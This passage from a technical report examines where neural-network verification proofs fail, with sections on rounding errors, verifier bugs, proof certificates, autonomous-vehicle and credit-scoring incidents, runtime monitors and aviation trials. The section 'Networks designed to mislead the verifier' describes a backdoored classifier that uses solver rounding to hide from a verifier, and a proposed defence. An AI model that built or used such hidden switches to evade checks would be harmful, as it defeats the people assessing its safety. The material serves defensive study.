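Such failures should be rare on ordinary inputs, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove. If the worst-case scores of a lender's applicants are spread evenly over a range of 1, and rounding can move a score by a millionth, then rounding could invalidate about one proof in a million.

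Jia and Rinard prefer verifiers that round every limit outwards, so that the limits also contain the rounding errors of the deployed software. They reject safety margins, such as verifying robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because nobody has shown that any particular margin is large enough, and a developer can scale a network's scores so that tiny errors become large. The outward-rounded limits have to be calculated for a particular way of running the network, and Jia and Rinard recommend that the verifier's developers state which one they assumed.

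### Networks designed to mislead the verifier

A dishonest supplier can do much more damage by designing the network to exploit the rounding error. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a hidden switch to a classifier of handwritten digits. In the deployed network, a small mark on an image turns the switch on, and the network gives the wrong digit. The switch depends on a sum that MIPVerify's solver rounds to zero, so it never turns on in the verifier's calculation. MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%.

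Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% but disrupted the exact cancellation on which the switch depends. In about half of the altered networks, the switch stays off permanently, so the network is safe if the buyer deploys the altered version. In the other half, the switch still works, but the verifier can usually detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. The team offers this only as a defence against its own attack and expects that other attacks are possible.

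*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that the problem also affects verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. Its networks behave well in exact arithmetic but swap the two classes in a particular deployment environment because of the precision and order of the calculations there. A sound verifier based on bound propagation can therefore prove a property that holds for the formula but not for the deployed network. To avoid this, a verifier would have to cover the deployed calculation, including every order of addition that the environment allows, which takes much more computation.

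These attacks pose little risk to a bank that trained its own network, since nobody designed the network to exploit rounding. A bank that buys a network cannot assume this, so it should choose the runtime environment before verification and not change it afterwards.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind, with 15 minutes for each. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. Several tools reported bugs that did not exist, but one, PeSCo, sometimes declared unsafe programs safe.

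### Verifying the quantised network

Quantisation removes the problem. A quantised network restricts its weights and signals to multiples of a fixed step, so it can calculate with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as they fit in the available memory. Developers often quantise networks anyway to make them smaller and faster.

Jia and Rinard point out that exact arithmetic is possible even on floating-point hardware. If every signal and every weight is a multiple of 0.01, every product of the two is a multiple of 0.0001. Rounding a sum of these products to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 then gives the exact answer, as long as the sum's rounding error is less than half that step. The logic-gate networks that Kresse and colleagues tested on German Credit restrict signals further, to true or false.

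However, the proof has to be about the quantised network. Take an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.64 and an employment figure of 0.46. The toy credit network gives a score of 0.82 and refuses the loan, as it does for everyone whose figures are each within 0.01 of these. A quantised version that rounds its inputs to tenths rounds these figures to 0.6 and 0.5. Counted in tenths, the score is 10 − (12 − 5) + 6 = 9, which meets the cut-off of 9, so this version approves the loan. The proof that everyone in this range is refused therefore holds for the original network but not for the quantised one.

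A lender or manufacturer therefore has to verify the network after quantising it. The tools for this may be less mature, because when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had paid much less attention to training and verifying robust quantised networks than ordinary ones.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted the main-track answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They used two rules because some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' computer, while the tolerant rule also accepted one that came within a millionth of breaking it.

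| Verifier | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict rule | Wrong or unsupported answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The number of accepted refutations was the same under both rules, so the entire difference comes from "proved" verdicts. A tolerance of one millionth caused 433 accepted proofs to be scored as wrong. Some of these proofs may well be correct, since a near miss does not break the property, but the change in scoring shows how many verdicts depended on the last few digits.

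A tool can be penalised in the contest without having produced a false proof. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that NeuralSAT and CORA lost points because they wrote their results in a slightly different format from the one the organisers expected. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) records that NNV received 41 penalties on a single benchmark and solved none of its problems. No tool found a valid counterexample on that benchmark, so NNV's answers were probably false alarms.

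The contest can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually know the right answer only when some tool finds a counterexample, so if every tool wrongly reports "proved", nobody notices. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) acknowledges this and reports that large soundness bugs are rare, but that few or none of the tools fully account for floating-point rounding. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) proposes a benchmark of problems with hidden counterexamples, so any "proved" verdict on them must be wrong. It exposed bugs in some established verifiers.

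### Certificates that a small program can check

Ideally, an assessor would not have to trust the verifier. Proving that a verifier has no bugs is rarely practical. α,β-CROWN, for example, builds on seven earlier methods and libraries, as Ladner and colleagues describe. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as close to infeasible. Some verifiers instead produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

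The toy credit network shows what a certificate contains. To record the earlier proof that every applicant within 0.1 of (0.4, 0.6) scores at least 0.9, the verifier assumes that some applicant in the box scores less and derives a contradiction. If the first ReLU is on, the assumption and the limits of the box are

1 − x₁ + x₂ < 0.9,  x₁ ≤ 0.5,  −x₂ ≤ −0.5.

Adding the three lines gives 1 < 0.9, which is impossible. If the ReLU is off, the lines are

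1 + x₁ < 0.9,  −x₁ ≤ −0.3,

and they add up to 1 < 0.6. The certificate records the split into two cases and how many times to count each line, here once. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and do the additions. For larger networks the certificate is a tree of such splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this method for Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex verifier. If rounding leads Marabou to report "proved" wrongly, the sums at the end of some branch do not produce a contradiction, and the checker warns the user. The first checker was written in C++ and also used floating-point numbers, so it raised the same doubts on a smaller scale. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language that lets developers prove their code correct (*A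 Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so checking them involves no rounding.

The main obstacle is the size of the certificate, which needs a branch for every case the verifier examined. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that a complete proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. The methods that scale best are also harder to certify. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a version of bound propagation with a machine-checked proof of soundness, but its developers are still working on the branch-and-bound search and bound tuning that make α,β-CROWN effective. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory certificates for "proved" verdicts as a long-term goal for the contest.

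A certificate guards against bugs in the verifier, but it does not show that the deployed software computes the same function as the formula, so an assessor also needs evidence of that.

| What the assessor receives | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Network file with the final weights, after any quantisation | Whether it is identical to the file on the production system |
| Exact property file | Whether the region and the limits match the assurance claim |
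| Code that prepares inputs and turns scores into decisions | Whether, for example, twelve years of employment becomes 0.6 |
| Runtime environment: processor, library versions, number format | Whether the verifier's assumptions about rounding hold |
| Proof log and an independent checker | Whether the verdict follows from the network and property files |

In the contest's format, the property file describes a counterexample. If someone swaps the limits by mistake and asks for a debt ratio of at least 0.5 and at most 0.3, no applicant can fit, so any network passes. The certificate would also be valid, and only a person who reads the file would notice that the proof covers no applicants.

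### A verified car that hit the wall

Even with perfect software, a closed-loop proof depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested such a model on a small autonomous racing car in a building's hallways. The car's lidar measured distances with laser beams, and a neural network turned these distances into steering commands. The throttle stayed constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

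The team modelled the car's motion and calculated what each lidar beam should measure from each position between the walls. They trained the networks in this model with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. They then used reachability analysis to check that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner.

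The verifier could handle about 40 lidar beams, whereas a full scan has 1,081. The networks that the team used to drive the car took 21 beams as input. The network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time, and the model of the car and the lidar accounted for most of the rest.

The team tested 12 controllers on the car. The verifier had proved 7 of them safe but had run out of time or crashed on the other 5. Each controller made ten runs with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The car hit a wall in 11 of the 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 44 of the 120 with them uncovered.

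| Controllers | Crashes with reflective surfaces covered | Crashes with reflective surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 proved safe, TD3 | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 2 proved safe, DDPG | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 1 not proved safe, TD3 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 not proved safe, DDPG | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to lidar faults. When a beam hits a reflective surface, it may bounce away, and the lidar then reports no obstacle in that direction. The proof assumed that every beam returns the true distance to the wall. Covering the reflective surfaces removed most of these faults.

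With the surfaces covered, controllers that the verifier had proved safe crashed in 6 of 70 runs (9%), and the others crashed in 5 of 50 (10%). These figures do not support the team's conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving under those conditions. With the surfaces uncovered, crashes were much easier to predict from a controller's training algorithm than from whether it had been proved safe. DDPG controllers crashed in 38 of 60 runs and TD3 controllers in 6 of 60.

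The difficulty of the proof may have been more informative than the verdict. The verifier divided the range of starting positions into pieces to limit its overestimates. Pieces of 0.5 cm were small enough for the TD3 controllers it proved safe, but the two DDPG controllers needed pieces of 0.2 cm. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is more sensitive to its inputs, and the two DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs with the surfaces uncovered. With so few controllers, though, the link between smaller pieces and crashes could be another effect of the training algorithm.

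The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the corner. With those beams removed, four controllers completed between 24% and 83% of their simulated runs safely. But the team could not train a controller that coped reliably with such faults.

Published tests of verified controllers on real machines still appear to be rare, and later work has found gaps even in simulation. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the logic behind the earlier cruise-control proofs to show that a car on a single highway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind if its controller follows certain rules. They also found that the simulator for the same case study did not match its written specification. After trying to fix the inconsistencies, they found many counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in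 the simulated environment where the controller had learned to drive.

### Which gaps engineering can close

A firm can close the gaps in the arithmetic and in the verifier, at least for small networks, because everything it has to compare is software. It can quantise the network, verify that version, check the certificate with an independent program and lock the runtime environment. These steps take money and discipline but don't require new research. A library update can change the order of additions, so the firm has to recheck the proof's assumptions with each release. A mismatch between a simulator and its specification is also an engineering fault, and Prebet and colleagues found one by comparing the two.

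The lidar faults are harder to deal with because no file specifies how a laser beam reflects off every surface the car will pass. Engineers could add missing beams to the model, but five of 21 beams can fail in 20,349 combinations, and the controller reads the lidar 70 times in seven seconds. To keep the analysis manageable, they would have to decide which combinations are realistic, which they can learn only by taking measurements where the car will drive. A proof based on those measurements would hold only for faults like those they recorded.

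Lenders can have the same problem with data. If a credit bureau's feed fails and the software records the missing history as zero missed payments, the network receives a false input that looks ordinary. That input may lie well inside the verified region, in which case the decision would be provably robust but based on the wrong payment history.

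## What deployed credit and control systems meet

A failure of this kind began on 17 March 2022, when Equifax, one of the largest US credit bureaus, changed the code on the server that runs its scoring models. The server then used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate some inputs, including whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Scoring formulas such as FICO's processed these wrong inputs as usual, and Equifax sold the resulting scores to lenders until 8 April.

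Equifax counted more than 600,000 people who received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025). Thousands may have been offered worse credit terms as a result. Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs directly, so lenders' own models may have used them too. Another coding error that month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files, and Equifax was still removing the duplicates in November.

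The order came almost three years after the fault. According to the bureau's summary, CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring server. The $15 million penalty covers both the coding fault and long-running failures in how the company handled consumers' disputes. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

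A robustness proof about the scoring formula would have remained true, because the fault was in the code that prepared the inputs. The proof could still have guaranteed that some applicants' decisions stayed the same, if its region included the error. Suppose a stuck clock takes two years off everyone's employment in the toy credit network, which lowers that input by 0.1. The applicant at (0.4, 0.6) is still approved, as the proof for changes of up to 0.1 guarantees. The applicant at (0.6, 0.55) loses the loan because their score drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

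Such a fault also pushes everyone in the same direction. In the toy domain it turns about 9% of all possible applicants from approvals into refusals and helps nobody, whereas random typing errors would cause some mistakes in both directions. A proof about one applicant at a time cannot show this pattern, but the bureau can detect it much more simply by scoring the same few thousand files before and after each software release and investigating any difference.

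### When the same application means something else

Inputs can also be accurate but no longer predict default as they did when the lender built the model. In the earlier example, debt ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance of default equals the debt ratio, and the lender refuses everyone above 0.5. Suppose a recession adds 0.2 to everyone's chance of default, up to a maximum of 1, while the applications stay the same.

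| | Before the recession | During the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers who default | 25% | 45% |
| Decisions that are right | 75% | 73% |
| Decisions that an error of 0.05 cannot change | 90% | 90% |

The recession doesn't invalidate any of the proofs. It also barely changes overall accuracy, because the lender's refusals are now correct more often, so the lender would have to monitor the default rate among its borrowers to detect the effect.

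The pandemic changed what it meant for a credit account to be reported as current. The US CARES Act of 2020 generally required lenders that let a borrower postpone payments to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. Someone who had lost a job could therefore have the same payment record as someone still paying every month. A network trained on older records would have learned that a current account was a good sign, and no proof about the network can help a lender tell apart two borrowers whose inputs are identical.

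A change in the mix of applicants is easier to detect. If debt ratios fall between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of spreading from 0 to 1, the share of applicants within 0.05 of the cut-off rises from 10% to 25%. Every proof about an individual applicant stays true, but a lender that had told its supervisor that small errors could not change 90% of its decisions would now be wrong. It could find this out the same day by counting the applicants near the cut-off.

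### Applicants who respond to the score

Some applicants change their figures to get approved. The toy lender refuses an applicant at (0.6, 0.4), who scores 0.8. If the applicant borrows from a relative and pays down a credit card until the recorded debt ratio is 0.5, the score rises to 0.9 and the lender approves the loan. The refusal was robust only to errors smaller than 0.05, so no verifier could have proved it robust to a change this large. Someone who paid down the card from savings would have the same inputs and might well deserve the loan.

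Proofs are more useful against applicants who try to raise their scores than against a recession. Because the toy network's score can change only so fast, an applicant who scores 0.5 must change at least one input by 0.2 or more to reach 0.9, and the lender can judge whether people could plausibly make a change that large. A proof of monotonicity would also rule out raising a score by borrowing more, which some applicants can do in the toy network.

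The lender still needs to know which inputs people can alter, and by how much. The search that found thousands of valid applications able to fool a bank's overdraft model suggests that alterable inputs can be a serious weakness. If applicants learn the cut-off, many will also aim just above it, where a small error is most likely to reverse the decision.

### Glare, floodwater and a school bus

Public investigations of road vehicles give more detail about individual failures. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a software runtime monitor to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and to warn the driver.

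NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises concerns about how Tesla's FSD handles conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some of them, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested a later update to the system's monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

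The regulator upgraded its inquiry in March 2026 but has not concluded that the system is defective. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver. An engineer would need similar measurements to choose a realistic region for a proof.

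Tesla has not published a robustness proof for this system. A proof that allowed each pixel of a clear image to change slightly would not cover glare that washes out part of the picture. The fog blends that Ghalan and colleagues used would come closer to glare, but their proof covered how steering in fog compares with steering in clear weather, not whether a system detects a vehicle ahead.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,791 driving systems over a different problem. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting an impassable flooded lane, according to recall papers quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road and entered the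 water at reduced speed.

An engineer could have proved that the car always slows when it detects a flooded lane. The proof would have been valid, but the property was too weak to keep the car out of the water. This would be true whether a network or a hand-written rule chose the car's speed in the flood, which is not public. The ACAS Xu prototype showed the same weakness in simulation, where individually acceptable advisories could still lead to a collision.

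In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reports preliminary findings on a failure outside the driving software. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hit.

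Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles a month earlier. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before its signals ended. Waymo reported that all the affected cars had received the update, but the update could not guarantee that the remote assistant would answer correctly.

The table sorts the cases by where the failure lay, assuming someone had proved the model robust to small input errors or, in the flood case, proved that the car slows.

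| Case | Where the failure fell | What would have happened to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, same applications | Inside the region | True, but does not concern repayment |
| Postponed payments reported as current | Inside the region | True, but the input has a new meaning |
| Applicant moves debt to a relative | Outside the region | True, but does not cover so large a change |
| Equifax date fault | Outside the model | True, but the model received wrong inputs |
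| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | Outside the region | True, but does not cover the images |
| Waymo car in floodwater | Inside the region | True, but the property was too weak |
| Waymo car at the school bus | Outside the model | Irrelevant, because a person gave the wrong answer |

None of these failures would have made the proof false. Investigators look into crashes and large faults, however, so they can miss smaller failures that a robustness proof could prevent. If a one-month typing error turns an approval into a refusal, neither the applicant nor the lender is likely to notice. Such failures may therefore be common in lending without appearing in any official record.

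### How a monitor and a fallback work

Engineers usually handle conditions outside the verified region by checking the system while it runs. In the earlier car-following example, a monitor could calculate each second whether the network's command would keep the gap g above v²/10, the distance needed to stop at closing speed v. If not, the monitor would apply the brakes instead.

With a gap of 21 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, for example, the monitor would reject an acceleration of 1 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s² instead. After one second, the gap would be 13.5 m and the closing speed 5 m/s, and the car would need only another 2.5 m to stop. The safety argument depends on the brakes and the physics, so the network can be any size and needs no proof of its own.

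The argument holds only if the measured gap is accurate. If the sensor reads 21 m when the true gap is 18 m, the monitor lets the network hold the car's speed, because it calculates a gap of 11 m after one second. The true gap will be 8 m, and the car needs 10 m to stop. Engineers can allow for an error of this size by subtracting 3 m from every reading, but that does not help when the sensors never detect a vehicle, as in some of the Tesla crashes.

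### Checking a certificate during operation

Most machines have no safety rule this simple, so engineers may train a second network to supply one. This network computes a barrier function B, which must be at least zero in every starting state, be negative in every unsafe state, and never fall below zero as the machine moves. If B meets these conditions, a machine that begins in a starting state never reaches an unsafe one.

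For the car, B = g − v²/10 works when the car brakes fully. The gap changes at the rate −v and the closing speed at the rate a, so

dB/dt = −v − va/5.

With a = −5 this is zero, so B does not decrease. When a network computes B, someone has to verify the conditions over the whole state space, and the computation this requires grows quickly.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify the barrier function only in the part of the state space the machine is about to enter. At each step, their monitor computes every state the machine could reach within a set time and checks the function there. This computation requires the limits on the controller's commands, but no model of how the controller works. With ten grid points per dimension, covering a six-dimensional space takes a million points, while covering a single path through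 it takes only about ten.

The check must finish early enough for the fallback to act. If the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that takes 3 seconds, each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier proved two small barrier networks correct and a larger, 16-layer one incorrect, but timed out after two hours on an 8-layer one. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time. The team acknowledges that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe region, where a fallback may also have too little time to act.

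For the 16-layer network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. It raised none for the two networks that the verifier had proved correct. A warning means that the barrier function fails somewhere the satellite might go, so many of the runs with warnings might have ended safely. An operator who checked 20 seconds ahead would still have to switch to the fallback in more than half of the 323 runs.

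### Shielding only what the proof leaves out

A monitor that checks every command can be slow, and its replacement commands may stop the machine from doing its job. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore use verification to find where the monitor is unnecessary. They split a robot's controller into two networks. The large one processes images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to the small one, which also receives safety sensor readings and chooses the action.

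The team analyses only the small network, which has two layers of 32 neurons. The team requires the safety rules to hold for every list the large network could send, so a misunderstood instruction cannot cause an unsafe action in the certified region. Outside that region, a component called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The table gives the team's simulation results. One version of the indoor task used an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into actions.

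| Task | Input space certified | Steps on which the shield replaced the action | Success rate without and with the shield | Violation rate without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% and 100% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% |

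With the shield on, no run broke a safety rule. For the off-the-shelf model, the shield prevented violations in 2.7% of runs but lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. That model also needed about nine times as many replacements as the custom one, although a larger part of its input space was certified. As with loan applicants, the practical value of certification depends on how often real inputs fall in the certified region, not on how much of the input space it covers.

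The certificate is also weaker than a robustness proof, because it comes from sampling and is designed to give 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region breaks the rules. A robot does not visit all states equally often, so it could spend much more than 0.5% of its time in the faulty part. Corsi and colleagues account for this in their bound on the violation rate. If the robot visits some states 20 times as often as it would under an even spread, the bound for the custom indoor model is about 8% of steps, far above any violation rate the team observed.

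The team also tried a version of the indoor controller on a real robot. It collided in none of 18 runs with the shield on and in 5 of 18 (27.8%) with the shield off. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. The shield was active on 7.8% of steps, though this may include steps where it checked an action without replacing it. Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

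Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on properly calibrated safety sensors. The verified racing car's lidar sometimes missed reflective walls, and a shield that relied on the same lidar would have missed them too. Tesla's monitor has a similar weakness if it judges visibility from the same cameras that glare has impaired. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the background to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. A monitor that uses a different kind of sensor from the controller is less likely to fail at the same time.

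### Why a lender has no equivalent of braking

A lender can also monitor its inputs and stop the network from deciding when an applicant falls outside the verified region. But the lender has no safe fallback, because refusing the loan harms an applicant who would have repaid it, while approving it may leave the applicant with a debt they cannot afford and the lender with a loss.

Referring the applicant to a loan officer is often the best option, but it takes time and the officer can be wrong, as the remote assistant was about the school bus. Suppose the toy lender refers every applicant in the borderline region, which covers 18% of the domain. If applicants are spread evenly across the domain, 100,000 applications a year would lead to 18,000 referrals, which would take 6,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Applicants would also have to wait, and a buyer who needs a mortgage by Friday could lose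 the house.

The delays would probably fall unevenly. If the lender chooses its verified region to cover typical past applicants, the people outside it will be those with unusual records, such as recent immigrants or people who have rarely borrowed. The monitor could apply the same rule to everyone and still delay these groups more often. The lender would need to compare referral rates between groups, because a proof about the network does not measure them.

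Feedback also arrives much later in lending. A tank's operator can read the new water level after a minute, but a lender must wait at least 90 days to see whether a borrower falls 90 days behind. Whatever the law requires lenders to monitor, monitoring therefore mostly helps them find out that a model needs replacing. It cannot undo decisions the model has already made.

### Verification after retraining

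A robustness proof applies to a single set of weights, so it does not cover the new model when a lender or manufacturer replaces the old one. Suppose the toy lender retrains its network and the formula changes from 2x₁ − x₂ to 2.3x₁ − x₂. The applicant at (0.4, 0.6) now scores 1.08 instead of 1.2 and still gets the loan. But with an error of 0.1 in each input, the same applicant could appear as (0.5, 0.5), score 0.85 and be refused, which the old proof ruled out for the original network.

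A proof with some slack can still hold after a small change to the network. In the old network, the lowest score within 0.1 of this applicant was 1.0, while the cut-off was 0.9. If only the coefficient of 2 changes, approval remains certain until that coefficient exceeds 2.2. Ordinary retraining changes all the weights, so in practice the firm has to run the verifier again. Corsi and colleagues' verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes for their simulated tasks, which is manageable even if a firm retrains every week.

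In the split design, the small network's certificate holds for every list of numbers the large network could send it. Engineers can therefore retrain the large network and keep the certificate, provided they leave the small one unchanged. A single large driving network would need a new proof for each release. NHTSA has asked Tesla which software version was running in each crash, and a proof for any other version would not apply to the software in that crash.

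A lender can sometimes respond to a shift by moving the cut-off instead of retraining. The proved minimum score of 1.0 still guarantees approval if the cut-off rises to 0.95, but not if it rises to 1.05, and the lender can see this without rerunning the verifier. If the recession has changed which applicants are risky, moving the cut-off is not enough and the lender has to retrain the network. The new network may fail a check that the old one passed. Until the lender fixes the new network, it has to choose between the old one, which has a proof but is known to be out of date, and the new one, which is more accurate but lacks that proof.

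## Industrial trials of formal methods in aviation

A firm that must reverify a network after each retraining needs to know whether verifiers can handle its own networks, not just the ones researchers use. Several aerospace manufacturers have tested this, some of them with EASA. Their networks estimate how long a bearing will last, how much stress an aircraft part is under, or which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

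Developers of conventional avionics software test every part of the code and trace each part back to a requirement, which helps show that the software does nothing unintended. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) points out that neither kind of evidence reveals much about a neural network. The program that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few inputs can exercise all of it, whatever the network has learned, and no single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement. Cofer's alternatives for ruling out unintended behaviour are formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense training and test data.

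### A network that estimates the life of bearings

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published the results of a joint project called *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, or ForMuLA. Learning assurance is EASA's term for showing that a developer has trained and checked a model properly. The project's test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Its output supports maintenance on the ground and does not control flight.

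A wrong estimate can still be costly, because an airline may replace a bearing too early or too late. But according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), an airline can receive credit for health monitoring on the ground only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety, and only after its authority has checked that the algorithm is effective and reliable.

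The project used formal methods together with statistical techniques to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Collins also contributed networks for the same task to the yearly verification contest, where Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within set limits when the measurements change slightly around a given point.
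- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the required direction when measurements shift by between 5% and 20% from a given point.
- If-then rules: if the measurements lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range too.

The if-then rules can exclude a network that gives every bearing the same estimate, which might pass the other two checks.

The 2026 winner settled every problem on these networks, so current tools can handle networks of this size. The results do not show how often an estimator would malfunction in service, because Collins chose the problems for a contest between verifiers.

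EASA concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key certification objectives in its machine learning guidance. It also found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models with many inputs, and the report recommends no particular method or tool. When it announced the report, EASA said that the project had identified some formal methods as an efficient "means of compliance", the aviation term for a way for an applicant to show that it meets a requirement. A developer could therefore offer a proof as evidence for those objectives but would still need other evidence for the rest.

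### From test points to the whole domain

A developer would like to show that the bearing estimator is stable for every possible set of measurements. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced this global property with local ones, each covering the region around one test point. They combined bound propagation with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. They left to future work the justification for this replacement, including evidence that it is feasible and mathematical limits on the error it introduces.

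Local proofs can leave gaps between the test points. Suppose a wear indicator runs from 0 to 1, the test points are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and a verifier proves stability within 5% of each value. The proof at 0.9 covers values from 0.855 to 0.945, but the proof at 0.1 covers only those from 0.095 to 0.105. The ten proofs cover half the scale, and the largest gaps are among bearings with little wear.

A percentage range may also describe sensor error poorly. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.02 at any reading, a 5% range at a reading of 0.1 covers only a quarter of the possible error. At 0.9, it covers more than twice the possible error, so the verifier may reject a network because of errors the sensor never makes. An engineer could avoid both problems by taking the range from the sensor's specification.

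### Stress in an aircraft structure

Airbus has published more detailed results from a trial. Simulating the stresses in an aircraft structure takes too much computing time for routine use, so its engineers train surrogate networks that imitate the simulation and run much faster. Airlines now plan structural maintenance on the cautious assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has had similarly heavy use. Fast stress estimates could let them plan maintenance for each aircraft separately.

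Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tested research prototypes of these networks. Each prototype estimates 81 stresses from 216 loads, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons. Airbus had previously checked stability by trying random loads near each test point. Random trials can cover very little of the possible input, because setting each of the 216 loads to the top or bottom of its range already gives about 10⁶⁵ combinations.

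The team required small changes in the loads to cause only small changes in the estimated stresses. Each load x could vary by 5% of its own value, and each stress estimate f(x) could then change by at most

1, if |f(x)| ≤ 10,
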